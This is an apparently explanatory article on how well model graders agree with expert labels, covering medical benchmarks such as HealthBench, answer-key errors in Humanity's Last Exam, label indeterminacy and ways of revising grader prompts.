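The grader passes if the test rules out, at the 5% level, that the replacement increases disagreement by more than 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40. A 10% increase would raise that to 0.44, so the lowest acceptable alpha for the mixed panel is 0.56.

In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the graders that were more accurate than the simulated humans and wrongly accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the better graders. On real data, graders that passed with 300 items needed an average of 115 to pass. Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items often suffice. That is enough to decide whether to replace one annotator, but an agreement rate measured on 100 items would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

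Across 20 datasets and 18 models, graders passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. On one image dataset that also had independent correct labels, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because in their simulations a grader answering at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1. They also acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the grader shares with people.

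### Single criteria and choices between answers

A grader can agree with an expert on most rubric criteria and still rank two answers differently. Suppose the answers are scored on ten equally weighted criteria, and the expert finds that the first meets seven and the second meets six. If the grader wrongly marks one criterion as unmet for the first answer and another as met for the second, it agrees with the expert on 18 of the 20 verdicts (90%) but reverses the order. A grader that wrongly marked the same two criteria as unmet for both answers would agree on only 80% of the verdicts but still get the order right.

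Weighting the criteria can widen the gap, and people may prefer an answer because of a trade-off that separate scores miss. *CriterAlign* (2026) predicts which of two pieces of code people will prefer. It changed an existing rubric method to compare both answers on each criterion, which raised the method's accuracy to 61.8%, 1.4 points higher than that of a grader that made one overall judgment.

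In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), human annotators also agreed more often when they compared images directly than when they rated them separately. At least four of five annotators agreed on 65.6% of 612 image pairs in direct comparisons, but on only 52.7% when the study converted separate ratings of the same images into comparisons.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that overall agreement can overstate how well a grader picks the best answer to a prompt. A grader scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, because much of the overall correlation came from score differences between prompts. Choosing the answer the grader scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that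 perfect selection would have. The grader also gave equal scores in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the grader to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

When grades serve as rewards in group relative policy optimization, a grader's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones does not affect the update, because the method compares only answers to the same question. A team that plans to train against a grader should therefore have experts label several answers to each question and measure agreement separately for each question.

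## Studies comparing graders with physicians, scientists and other experts

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that model graders in the 2023 MT-Bench study reached more than 80% agreement with people, the same level as among people. The human labels recorded which answer people preferred, so the study did not show whether a model can check a medical answer against a physician's requirements.

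### HealthBench's meta-evaluation

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models on health conversations, using criteria that physicians wrote. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of it for Japan and describe the scoring in *JHealthBench-L*. Each criterion carries positive points for desirable content or negative points for errors and safety risks. The grader checks each criterion separately. The score for a case is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total.

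OpenAI tested the grader by having physicians make the same yes-or-no decisions, which it called a meta-evaluation. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, who reanalyzed the data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. Most cases were judged by two physicians, and none by more than five. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases.

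GPT-4.1, the grader OpenAI chose, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. At a 77% pass rate, a grader that passed everything would score about 0.44, so GPT-4.1 could clearly tell some passes from failures. A more useful comparison is how often physicians agreed with each other, which ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as the model's agreement with physicians. The pooled figures are also close, since two physicians who disagree on 22.5% of cases at a 77% pass rate would have a macro-F1 of about 0.68 with each other.

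GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, which is a modest standard. The test also covered only 34 criteria, each applied to many responses, while HealthBench's scores depend largely on criteria that were each written for a single conversation. A grader could apply those 34 criteria well and still misread a criterion about one patient's drug interaction.

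Borgohain and Mariathas mention a similar result from MedHELM, a collection of medical tests. There, a jury of language models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. (This statistic measures how closely raters' scores match, with 1 for identical scores.)

### Four medical studies from 2026

HealthBench's method spread quickly. Hisada and colleagues, from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and the company Ubie, used it to pick a grader for their Japanese version. A group of Chinese hospitals and universities built Med Evidence Bench and checked it with three physicians who held the senior rank of chief physician (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*). At Alibaba, Zheng and colleagues compared graders with two groups of physicians for ClinConsensus. For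 *LiveMedBench* (2026), Yan, Ji and colleagues, from Lehigh University, Imperial College London and Harvard, had two physicians check a grader for cases collected from online medical forums.

| Study | Experts | Labeled verdicts | Grader | Macro-F1, grader and experts | Macro-F1, between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 186 physicians | 60,896 | GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 55–75% agreement |
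| Hisada and colleagues | Two physicians per case, disputes settled by the authors | 997 | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three chief physicians | 1,296 | gpt-oss-120b | 0.930 | 0.904 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two groups, 135 physicians in all | 82,500 matched pairs | GPT-5.1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Yan and colleagues | Two physicians | 292 | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Macro-F1 depends on the pass rate, so the gap between the last two columns is more informative than the grader scores alone. The grader is ahead in two studies, about level in ClinConsensus and well behind in LiveMedBench. However, the Japanese comparison gives the grader an advantage.

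### The Japanese study and its reference

Hisada and colleagues rewrote 79 patient consultations from HealthBench to suit Japanese practice, for example by changing emergency numbers to 119. For each case, two physicians who had not prepared it reviewed the criteria and, in the same sitting, judged whether one existing response met each criterion. The authors, some of them physicians, settled disagreements. After they dropped two cases with mismatched conversations, the trusted set had 997 verdicts, 48% of them "met".

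The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items that were worded identically for both, with a kappa of 0.51 and a balanced F1 (macro-F1) of 0.756. Nine grader configurations scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled labels, so all nine appear to beat the physicians.

But this comparison favored the graders, which were scored against labels the authors had already settled, while each physician was scored against one colleague's unsettled verdicts. Against the settled labels, the two physicians' original verdicts score 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader. That second comparison favors the physicians, because the settled labels largely came from those same verdicts. A third physician who had marked the answers independently would have been a fairer benchmark.

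Hisada and colleagues also ran a smaller check in English, with less favorable results. They found 52 of their cases in HealthBench's public meta-evaluation, with 852 physician labels on 412 items. Graders working in English scored 0.667 to 0.674 against those physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. The sample is small, and the responses and criteria differ from the Japanese ones, but in this check nobody had resolved the physicians' disagreements beforehand.

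### Choosing a grader by a rule fixed in advance

The Japanese team wrote down how it would choose a grader before it compared the candidates. This prevents a team from looking at the results and then settling on the measure that favors its preferred model. The rule had these parts:

1. Rank the candidates by balanced F1 against the physicians' settled labels, with 0.756, the physicians' agreement with each other, as a reference line.
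2. Treat a candidate as no worse than the best if the 95% interval for its difference from the best stays above −0.03.
3. Among those candidates, prefer a model that runs on the laboratory's own machines, then the cheapest commercial one.
4. Exclude any grader with more than 1% unreadable or truncated verdicts, or with less than 90% agreement across three runs on the same items.
5. If the grader shares a developer with a model it grades, also report that model's rank under a second grader.

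Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on one graphics processor, scored highest, at 0.851, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The rule counted two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash and one of Claude Opus 5.5 as statistically no worse. The team used Qwen as its main grader and the cheaper Gemini setting as its second. At list prices, Gemini cost $0.00084 per verdict and Opus $0.00586. GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest, at 0.795, so general ability was a poor guide to performance on this task.

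More reasoning didn't help either. With a medium amount of reasoning, Qwen's score fell to 0.825, and the 95% interval for the drop ran from 0.003 to 0.048.

Choosing the best of nine involves luck, even when the rule is fixed in advance. Qwen scored between 0.845 and 0.852 in three further runs, but those runs used the same 997 labels. Its lead over Gemini was only 0.005, well within the margin of error.

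The rule's use of cost is sensible, though, because there is little reason to pay seven times as much for one grader when several are indistinguishable on the available labels. Comparing all the candidates cost about $15 in commercial model fees, while writing and reviewing the benchmark took about 80 hours of physicians' time.

### How much depends on the criteria

Zhao and colleagues report the closest match between a grader and physicians. From tasks based on real laboratory reports, they randomly drew 159 items, three for each of 53 conditions. Three chief physicians who had not helped write the criteria marked DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers without seeing one another's verdicts or the grader's. The grader, built on gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.930 against the physicians' majority vote (95% interval 0.915 to 0.945).

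For the human benchmark, they compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. The average was 0.904. Both comparisons used a reference that combined several opinions, so this benchmark is fairer than the Japanese one.

The way they wrote the criteria probably contributed to the high scores. Each criterion describes a single expected or prohibited behavior, and every medical claim is linked to a passage in a guideline or another approved source. Results varied with the kind of judgment required:

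| Type of criterion | Grader | Average physician |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying relevant information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| Matching the case to evidence | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Clinical recommendation | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Applying evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |

The grader and the physicians both did best on calculations, where there is a correct number to look for, and worst on recommendations and on applying evidence to the patient. Zhao and colleagues caution against treating the grader's higher scores on the two evidence categories as an advantage, because the physicians found those criteria ambiguous and few answers met the criteria for matching evidence.

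Critical errors were the only category where the physicians did better than the grader. The difference is small and the grader's interval is wide, from 0.825 to 0.970, but mistakes in this category have a large effect on scores. The benchmark gives an answer no points if the grader finds a single safety-critical error, so an answer loses all the points it earned after one false alarm.

Their rule for accepting the grader was also lenient. The grader could pass by reaching the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or by having a 95% interval that included the physicians' average. The second criterion is easier to meet with fewer labels, because a smaller sample widens the interval. This grader did not depend on that leniency, but a poor grader tested on a tiny trusted set might pass because of it.

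LiveMedBench shows that clear criteria aren't always enough to make an automated grader agree with physicians. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the benchmark's criteria from advice that physicians had posted online. Two physicians checked 292 of these criteria from 50 cases; one approved 96% and the other 91%. When the two marked responses, they agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.89, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.76 against them. Vague criteria can't easily explain that gap, since the physicians interpreted the criteria in much the same way.

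The result may be weaker because of the grader, which was the same model OpenAI had used a year earlier, or because of these cases. Nobody ran gpt-oss-120b on the LiveMedBench labels or GPT-4.1 on the chief physicians' labels, so the two explanations can't be separated. With 292 verdicts from 50 cases, the exact size of the gap is also uncertain, though 13 points is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

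Yan and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to score each response as a whole, without the criteria. Its scores correlated at 0.26 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.54 when it used the criteria. With only 50 cases, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.02 to 0.50 and 0.31 to 0.71. The physicians had also marked responses against the criteria, which probably favored the grader that used them.

In HealthBench, its Japanese version, Med Evidence Bench and ClinConsensus, the grader received expert knowledge through the criteria, not through a physician's model answer. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that their validation can't show whether a grader would notice an error that nobody anticipated.

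### Graders that are stricter than physicians

An agreement score does not show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3% as met. Its macro-F1 was still 0.759, close to the 0.772 between the two groups. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 0.777 without training on physicians' labels and 0.826 after it.

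Zheng and colleagues kept GPT-5.1 as their main grader, partly because it had not learned from their labels and partly because its strictness made the results conservative. However, that strictness fits poorly with their scoring, which gives a response credit only if it meets at least ten of 30 criteria. They took this threshold from physicians' marks on answers written by other physicians, but GPT-5.1 marks only about 70% as many criteria as met as physicians do. If that ratio held for a typical response, the response would need to meet about 14 criteria by the physicians' count to get ten from GPT-5.1.

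The choice of grader also somewhat affected the ranking. GPT-5.1 and the physician-trained grader ranked four of the same models in their top five, but only two of the same models in their top three.

All nine graders in the Japanese study were also stricter than the physicians' settled labels. On a scale where 1 is full marks, Qwen's case scores were 0.046 too low on average, and those of the cheaper Gemini setting were 0.141 too low. These two graders were nearly tied on individual criteria, at 0.851 and 0.846, but their average case scores would differ by almost 0.1. GPT-6.1-Sol scored cases 0.219 too low on average. Its typical error on a case, 0.261, was larger than the typical difference between two physicians, 0.235, although it had beaten the physicians' benchmark on individual criteria.

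The grader's instructions are one likely cause. HealthBench's grading prompt, which the Japanese team translated, tells the grader to reject a criterion if any part of it is unmet, though an answer need not include every example a criterion lists. A physician may be more willing to credit an answer that covers the main point. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score whole responses without criteria, it was instead too lenient and gave high marks to poor answers.

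A constant bias in a grader's scores does little harm when a team only wants to rank models, but it matters a great deal when the team reports that a model meets half of physicians' requirements or releases a model once its score passes a fixed threshold.

### Business decisions

Business advice gives a grader fewer concrete details to check than medical answers do, since medical criteria often come down to whether an answer mentions a particular test or warning. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues at Sovrano AI (2026) recruited 47 people with management experience in Europe to write 413 tasks in finance, marketing, business and product management. Each task came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. The tasks describe specific situations, such as a staffing decision in Germany that has to go through the works council.

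Two experts evaluated every answer from six models, spending about five hours on each set of six. They scored five qualities from 1 to 5, marked the checklist and ranked the answers by preference. Arnal and colleagues conclude that automatic measures fall short on such tasks and that human evaluation is the best way to assess them.

Their data also show that expert-level agreement is hard to define here. They compared experts' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Between two experts, tau was 0.34 for the preference rankings, 0.35 for rankings based on the quality scores and 0.43 for those based on the checklist. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.34 means that two experts put a pair of answers in the same order about two-thirds of the time. A grader that agreed with one expert at that rate would be doing as well as a second expert,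 even though its tau would look low.

The experts agreed somewhat more when they used the checklist, as one might expect with specific criteria. Each expert was also fairly consistent across the three methods, with a tau of 0.67 to 0.77 between the same person's rankings. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from what different people value in an answer.

Averaging over many tasks removed much of this noise. In repeated samples of 100 tasks, the experts' scores typically distinguished each model from the next in the ranking at the 1% significance level. For 33 tasks, experts also evaluated answers by the task writers, without being told who wrote them. By the benchmark's pass mark, these human answers solved 92.4% of the 33 tasks, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the full set. A reasonable test of an automated grader on such work would be whether it reproduces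 the ranking and the large gap between human and model answers, since the experts themselves don't agree closely on every answer.

The way the tasks were selected complicates any such test. Before accepting a task, Arnal and colleagues had one model answer it and another grade the answer against the checklist. The task's author had to revise it until the answer met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, which took about 30 attempts. Some of those revisions probably made the task harder. Others may have worked because the grader wrongly rejected a good answer, in which case the final set contains more of that grader's errors than an ordinary sample would.

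### Whose answers the experts labeled

Agreement also varies with which model wrote the answers. In ClinConsensus, agreement between the two groups of physicians, measured by macro-F1, was 0.837 on DeepSeek V3.2's answers but only 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, more than 28% of the cases had a macro-F1 below 0.6, compared with about 6% for the three models with the highest agreement. Zheng and colleagues found that the hard cases often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Different physicians marked different models' answers, so some of the variation may come from the physicians.

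Zhao and colleagues labeled only DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers, then used the grader to score ten systems. They also used it on 852 shorter scenarios, a type of task they had not checked it on.

In the Japanese study, the labeled answers came from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. The team then graded 18 other models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, and several Japanese models with only 8 billion parameters. HealthBench's physician labels date from 2025, so testing a new grader on them shows how it handles answers from that year's models.

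ClinConsensus is the exception, because its physicians labeled answers from the same 11 models that the benchmark ranks. Those labels do not cover any model added later.

In all five medical studies, the benchmark's developers also chose the grader and organized its validation. Some had a further stake in the result. OpenAI tested its own GPT-4.1, and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, trained a Qwen grader for a benchmark that ranks two Qwen models. Alibaba's use of GPT-5.1 for the main scores reduces that concern, as does the Japanese team's use of a second grader. Publishing the labeled answers lets outsiders test the grader, as Borgohain and Mariathas did with the physicians' side of HealthBench.

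## Disagreement and error among the experts

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench's cases, and the data don't show why any two of them disagreed. One physician may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a sentence. The criterion may be ambiguous. If it asks whether an answer recommends urgent care, for example, physicians may disagree about whether telling the patient to see a doctor the same day meets it. Or both physicians may have read everything the same way but accept different levels of risk.

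Slips call for *adjudication*, in which another expert, often a senior one, reviews the disagreement and decides the label. An ambiguous question or criterion needs rewriting, for example to say "within 24 hours" instead of "urgently". When experts' professional judgments really differ, there is no mistake to correct, so it makes sense to keep all the labels and record that, say, six of ten physicians passed the answer. Using the wrong remedy does harm. For example, if an adjudicator picks one reading of an ambiguous criterion, the label will seem settled, but a grader that reasonably chose the other reading will look wrong.

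Criteria can be ambiguous even when experts approve their wording. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians review the Japanese criteria, and the physicians agreed on whether the text needed revision for 93.7% of them. They agreed on whether an answer met a criterion in only 75.6% of cases, which left the researchers with about 220 disagreements to adjudicate.

### What explains the splits in HealthBench

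Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes with a model that adds up four parts:

verdict = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder,

where the verdict is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". The variance of the 60,896 verdicts then divides as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that few were consistently lenient or strict. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so the crowdsourcing remedy of dropping the worst workers would barely reduce disagreement here.

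Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remainder as noise in physicians' judgment, but their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes the difference between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. If two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, the average variance between verdicts on the same case is half that, or 0.11, which is about 60% of the total variance of 0.18. A little over a fifth of the total would then be differences between cases on which physicians agree.

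Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases experts would disagree on, with little success. The criterion accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, and no two of 26 medical specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. A model using features such as text length and wording ranked a split case above a unanimous one 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models based on the meaning of the text did no better than guessing. A team therefore needs at least two experts on each item to find the contested ones.

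One feature did matter. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only (real medical ambiguity) | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Reducible (missing context or unclear phrasing) | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing facts about the patient (reducible uncertainty) multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55, while real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. Apparently physicians can agree on whether an answer handles an open medical question well, but not on how to judge an answer without those facts.

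These categories predict individual splits poorly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Even so, if disagreement on the reducible cases fell to 13.2%, the overall rate for these 8,526 cases would drop from 19% to 13%, or by almost a third. This is a best case, since the two kinds of conversation may differ in other ways. Some facts may also have been left out deliberately. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, in the part of HealthBench that tests context seeking, and supplying the missing facts there would remove what it tests.

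The data can't separate mistakes from differences of judgment. Most cases (94.1%) have grades from exactly two physicians, so most disagreements have no majority, and no physician graded the same case twice. Individual physicians could be substantially inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined cases of atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

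### The agreement ceiling

Errors in the labels limit how well any grader can appear to do. Suppose every answer is clearly right or wrong, and experts err independently on 10% of their labels.

| Grader | Verdicts that are correct | Agreement with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 90% |
| Copies half of the experts' errors | 95% | 95% |
| Copies all of the experts' errors | 90% | 100% |
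| Makes its own errors on 10% of answers | 90% | 82% |

The perfect grader scores below both of the copying graders. Training on the experts' labels can be enough to produce copying, even if nobody intends it. A second expert would agree with these labels 82% of the time, and both the perfect grader and the full copy exceed that. Agreement alone can't show which of the two a team has, so someone has to recheck the labels on which the grader and the experts differ, along with a sample of those on which they agree.

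Label errors also make Youden's *J* depend on the pass rate, which removes its main advantage. Suppose experts mislabel 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a perfect grader has a *J* of 0.80 against their labels. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the experts reject 90 right answers by mistake and 90 of the 100 wrong ones. The perfect grader then rejects only half of the answers that the experts rejected, and its *J* falls to 0.49. Trusted sets with few wrong answers therefore need especially careful labeling.

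For HealthBench, the highest agreement a grader could reach with a physician depends on why physicians disagree with one another 22.5% of the time. At one extreme, every case has a correct verdict and each physician independently misses it 13% of the time, so the best possible grader would agree with a physician 87% of the time. At the other extreme, physicians as a group are evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest, so no grader could agree with a physician more than 77.5% of the time, which is also how often physicians agree with one another. Two labels per case are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

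Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709 mostly reflects disagreement among physicians rather than a weakness of the grader. This is plausible because, at HealthBench's pass rate, the highest possible macro-F1 would be about 0.78 in the first scenario and 0.75 in the second. The grader could therefore have improved by about 0.07 or 0.04, far less than the 0.29 between its score and 1.

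### Errors in answer keys

Many test sets give the grader an expert-written answer key instead of labels on individual answers. If the key is wrong, even a grader that applies it perfectly will reject correct answers. Several audits have checked the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI.

The way questions were collected for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) made errors likely. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium report that a submission went on to human review only if leading models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted keys are wrong, and models solve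 80% of the sound questions. Of every 100 submissions, the five with wrong keys and 19 sound ones survive, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers then had to catch these errors, but they didn't have to verify the full accuracy of an answer's written explanation if that would take more than about five minutes.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, published an audit of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human review and AI analysis, it found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

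The exam's creators, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), replied in *Humanity's Last Exam* with lower estimates of expert disagreement, 15.4% for the whole set and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed, so some of the gap between the two audits may come from the counting rule. Requiring more than one objection protects a correct but obscure answer from a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant work, but it can also protect a wrong answer that only one reviewer knows enough to challenge. Phan and colleagues announced an updated version called HLE-Rolling, though the account published in 2026 still describes each solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", which is hard to reconcile with even the lower rate.

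For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba then checked all 2,500 questions. They found 668 sound as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. For the revisions, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, models checked the results for consistency, and in-house experts chose or combined the final version. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 points where the team had changed the question or the answer, compared with 7 to 10 points overall. The ratio of these gains suggests that such changes affected about a quarter of the exam.

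Zhai and colleagues recorded defects in the question, the answer and the explanation separately, so their data distinguish wrong answer keys from unclear questions. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the initial check, they judged 38% of the answers to be wrong. Among those that failed in physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not settle about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. Adjudication works for the answers judged wrong, but the unsettled ones need better-specified questions or other experts.

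The boundary between disagreement and error isn't always clear. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both. The answer in the original key was less than 1, because graphics processors introduce small numerical differences. The Alibaba team classed this as wrong and changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. But both answers are defensible unless the question specifies whether it is about the algorithm or the hardware.

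The corrections barely changed the order of the seven models in the main results, but some gaps shrank. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from about 7 points to 5. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find possible errors and left the final decision to experts, so a wrong answer key was less likely to be noticed if models agreed with it. The remaining errors may therefore be disproportionately ones that models share, which are the hardest to notice when validating an automated grader.

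### Answers with more than one reasonable label

Sometimes a single expert would accept either verdict. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy*. It can arise because the rater lacks context or because a term such as "toxic" has no precise definition. Most studies use *forced choice*, where each rater has to pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a *response set*, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable.

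Suppose 100 physicians judge whether an answer meets a criterion. Forty would accept only "met", 30 only "not met", and 30 would accept either. If the last group splits evenly under forced choice, "met" wins 55 to 45. If all 30 choose "not met" to be cautious, "met" loses 40 to 60, although nobody's opinion of the answer has changed. A grader can match the physicians' views exactly and still disagree with the majority label because it chooses differently when either label is acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which labels each rater would accept unless the instructions specify what to do when several fit. For example, a 55–45 vote could also come from 100 physicians who each accept only one label.

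When these physicians give response sets, 70% accept "met" and 60% accept "not met." A team can also ask the grader for response sets several times and compare its percentages with the physicians'.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models as graders. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small seventh. When the graders were judged by response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude was 30% worse at matching people's decisions about what to filter out. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated human response sets by assuming how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They varied that assumption over the range they had measured in models. The experiment shows how badly forced choice can mislead, but it doesn't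 measure how often this happens with real experts. The tasks also involved rating qualities such as fluency and toxicity rather than specialist professional work.

They prefer to remove the indeterminacy, for example by adding a "maybe" option and explaining when to use it. Otherwise they recommend collecting response sets, which may take raters more effort. A team that already has forced-choice labels can collect both kinds of label on a small subset. In the simulations, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. If a team can't do even that, comparing the full distributions of labels usually works better than comparing majority votes.

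### Split labels and the four jobs of a trusted set

Majority voting and adjudication both work well when experts err independently. If each expert errs on 10% of labels, the majority of three errs on 2.8%. Two experts and an equally accurate adjudicator who settles their disagreements have the same error rate, but need an average of 2.18 labels per answer instead of three. An adjudicator who never erred would lower the rate to 1%, because the adjudicator never sees answers that both experts got wrong. There are many more of these answers when experts share a misconception.

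Choosing a grader doesn't require perfect labels if the errors are random. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a grader whose errors are independent of the label errors will agree with the labels at a rate of 0.1 + 0.8*a*, where *a* is its true accuracy. The better grader still tends to score higher, but a lead of ten points shrinks to eight. Indeterminate items are a bigger problem because they can reverse the ranking. A majority vote favors the grader that resolves doubtful cases as most of the panel does, and adjudication favors the one that resolves them as the adjudicator does. Response sets are most useful for these items.

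When mistakes cause most of the splits between experts, adjudicated labels are better for reporting agreement because they raise the highest agreement a grader can reach. The published data should still include the original verdicts so that readers can work out how often the experts disagreed. A majority vote also hides whether three experts were unanimous or split two to one. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest measures that separate cases on which physicians agreed from contested ones, so that a grader doesn't get the same penalty for missing an obvious error as for siding with a minority.

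Label quality matters most when the labels are used to correct a grader's average, because the correction moves that average toward the experts' average rather than the true one. If 90% of answers are right and experts err on 10% of labels, they pass only 82% of the answers. Adjudication at the error rate above would bring that to about 88%. When experts disagree because their judgments differ, rather than because some of them made mistakes, the team has to decide which average it wants. Suppose six in ten physicians would pass each of 100 answers. A typical physician would pass 60 of them, while a majority vote of the whole profession would pass all 100. The team can calculate either figure if it keeps the full distribution of labels, but not if it keeps only one adjudicated label per answer.

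To detect changes in a grader's errors, a team has to produce its labels the same way each time. Suppose it adjudicates the original trusted set but later has only one expert label each new answer. With the error rates above, a perfect grader's agreement with the labels would fall from about 97% to 90%, and the team could mistake the change in labeling for a change in the grader.

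## Adjusting a grader with trusted labels

A team that knows where its grader disagrees with expert labels can report the errors, correct the average score for them, or try to change the grader itself. Correcting the average may be enough for a leaderboard, but in training every verdict becomes a reward, so the individual verdicts have to improve. The methods below keep the grading model's weights fixed and change its instructions, the examples in its prompt, or how a program converts its scores.

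### Rewriting the instructions

GitHub Copilot suggests code edits while a programmer types, and Microsoft trains the model behind it with reinforcement learning. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), its developers describe how they revised the instructions of the language model that grades the suggestions:

1. Run the grader on recorded editing sessions that carry a good-or-bad label, based on signals such as whether the user accepted or dismissed a suggestion.
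2. Sort the verdicts into the four cells of the two-by-two table: correct passes, false passes, correct rejections and false rejections.
3. Draw random examples from each cell and have an AI agent look for patterns in the grader's mistakes.
4. Have the agent rewrite the instructions, then start again. Stop when the grader's pass rates for good and bad suggestions barely change between rounds.

After 24 rounds, false rejections had fallen by 8.4% and false passes by 1.1%. If those are relative changes, about 92 of every 100 false rejections remained. The developers measured these gains on the same samples that had guided the rewriting, which tends to overstate them. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports that one grader's agreement with people fell from 0.555 on the tuning answers to 0.350 on new ones. The labels are also weaker than expert labels, since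 a user may dismiss a correct edit because it came at a bad moment.

The Copilot policy often inserted the right code a line or two away from where it belonged. The main grader, which already had 14 quality criteria to apply, didn't reliably catch this, and the developers suspected that a longer list would make it worse at applying the rest. They instead added a second grader that checks only for misplaced insertions and sets the reward to zero when it finds one. They didn't measure its effect separately from that of the extra training data they added for the same fault.

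In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rewriting loop at Meta on answers that the loop hadn't used. Their grader compares a coding agent's change with a reference solution, and the labels record whether the change passed tests hidden from the grader. Each new reason to fail a change must come with a new reason to pass one, which keeps the grader from drifting toward rejecting everything. The researchers use a separate set of labels to choose which version of the instructions to keep.

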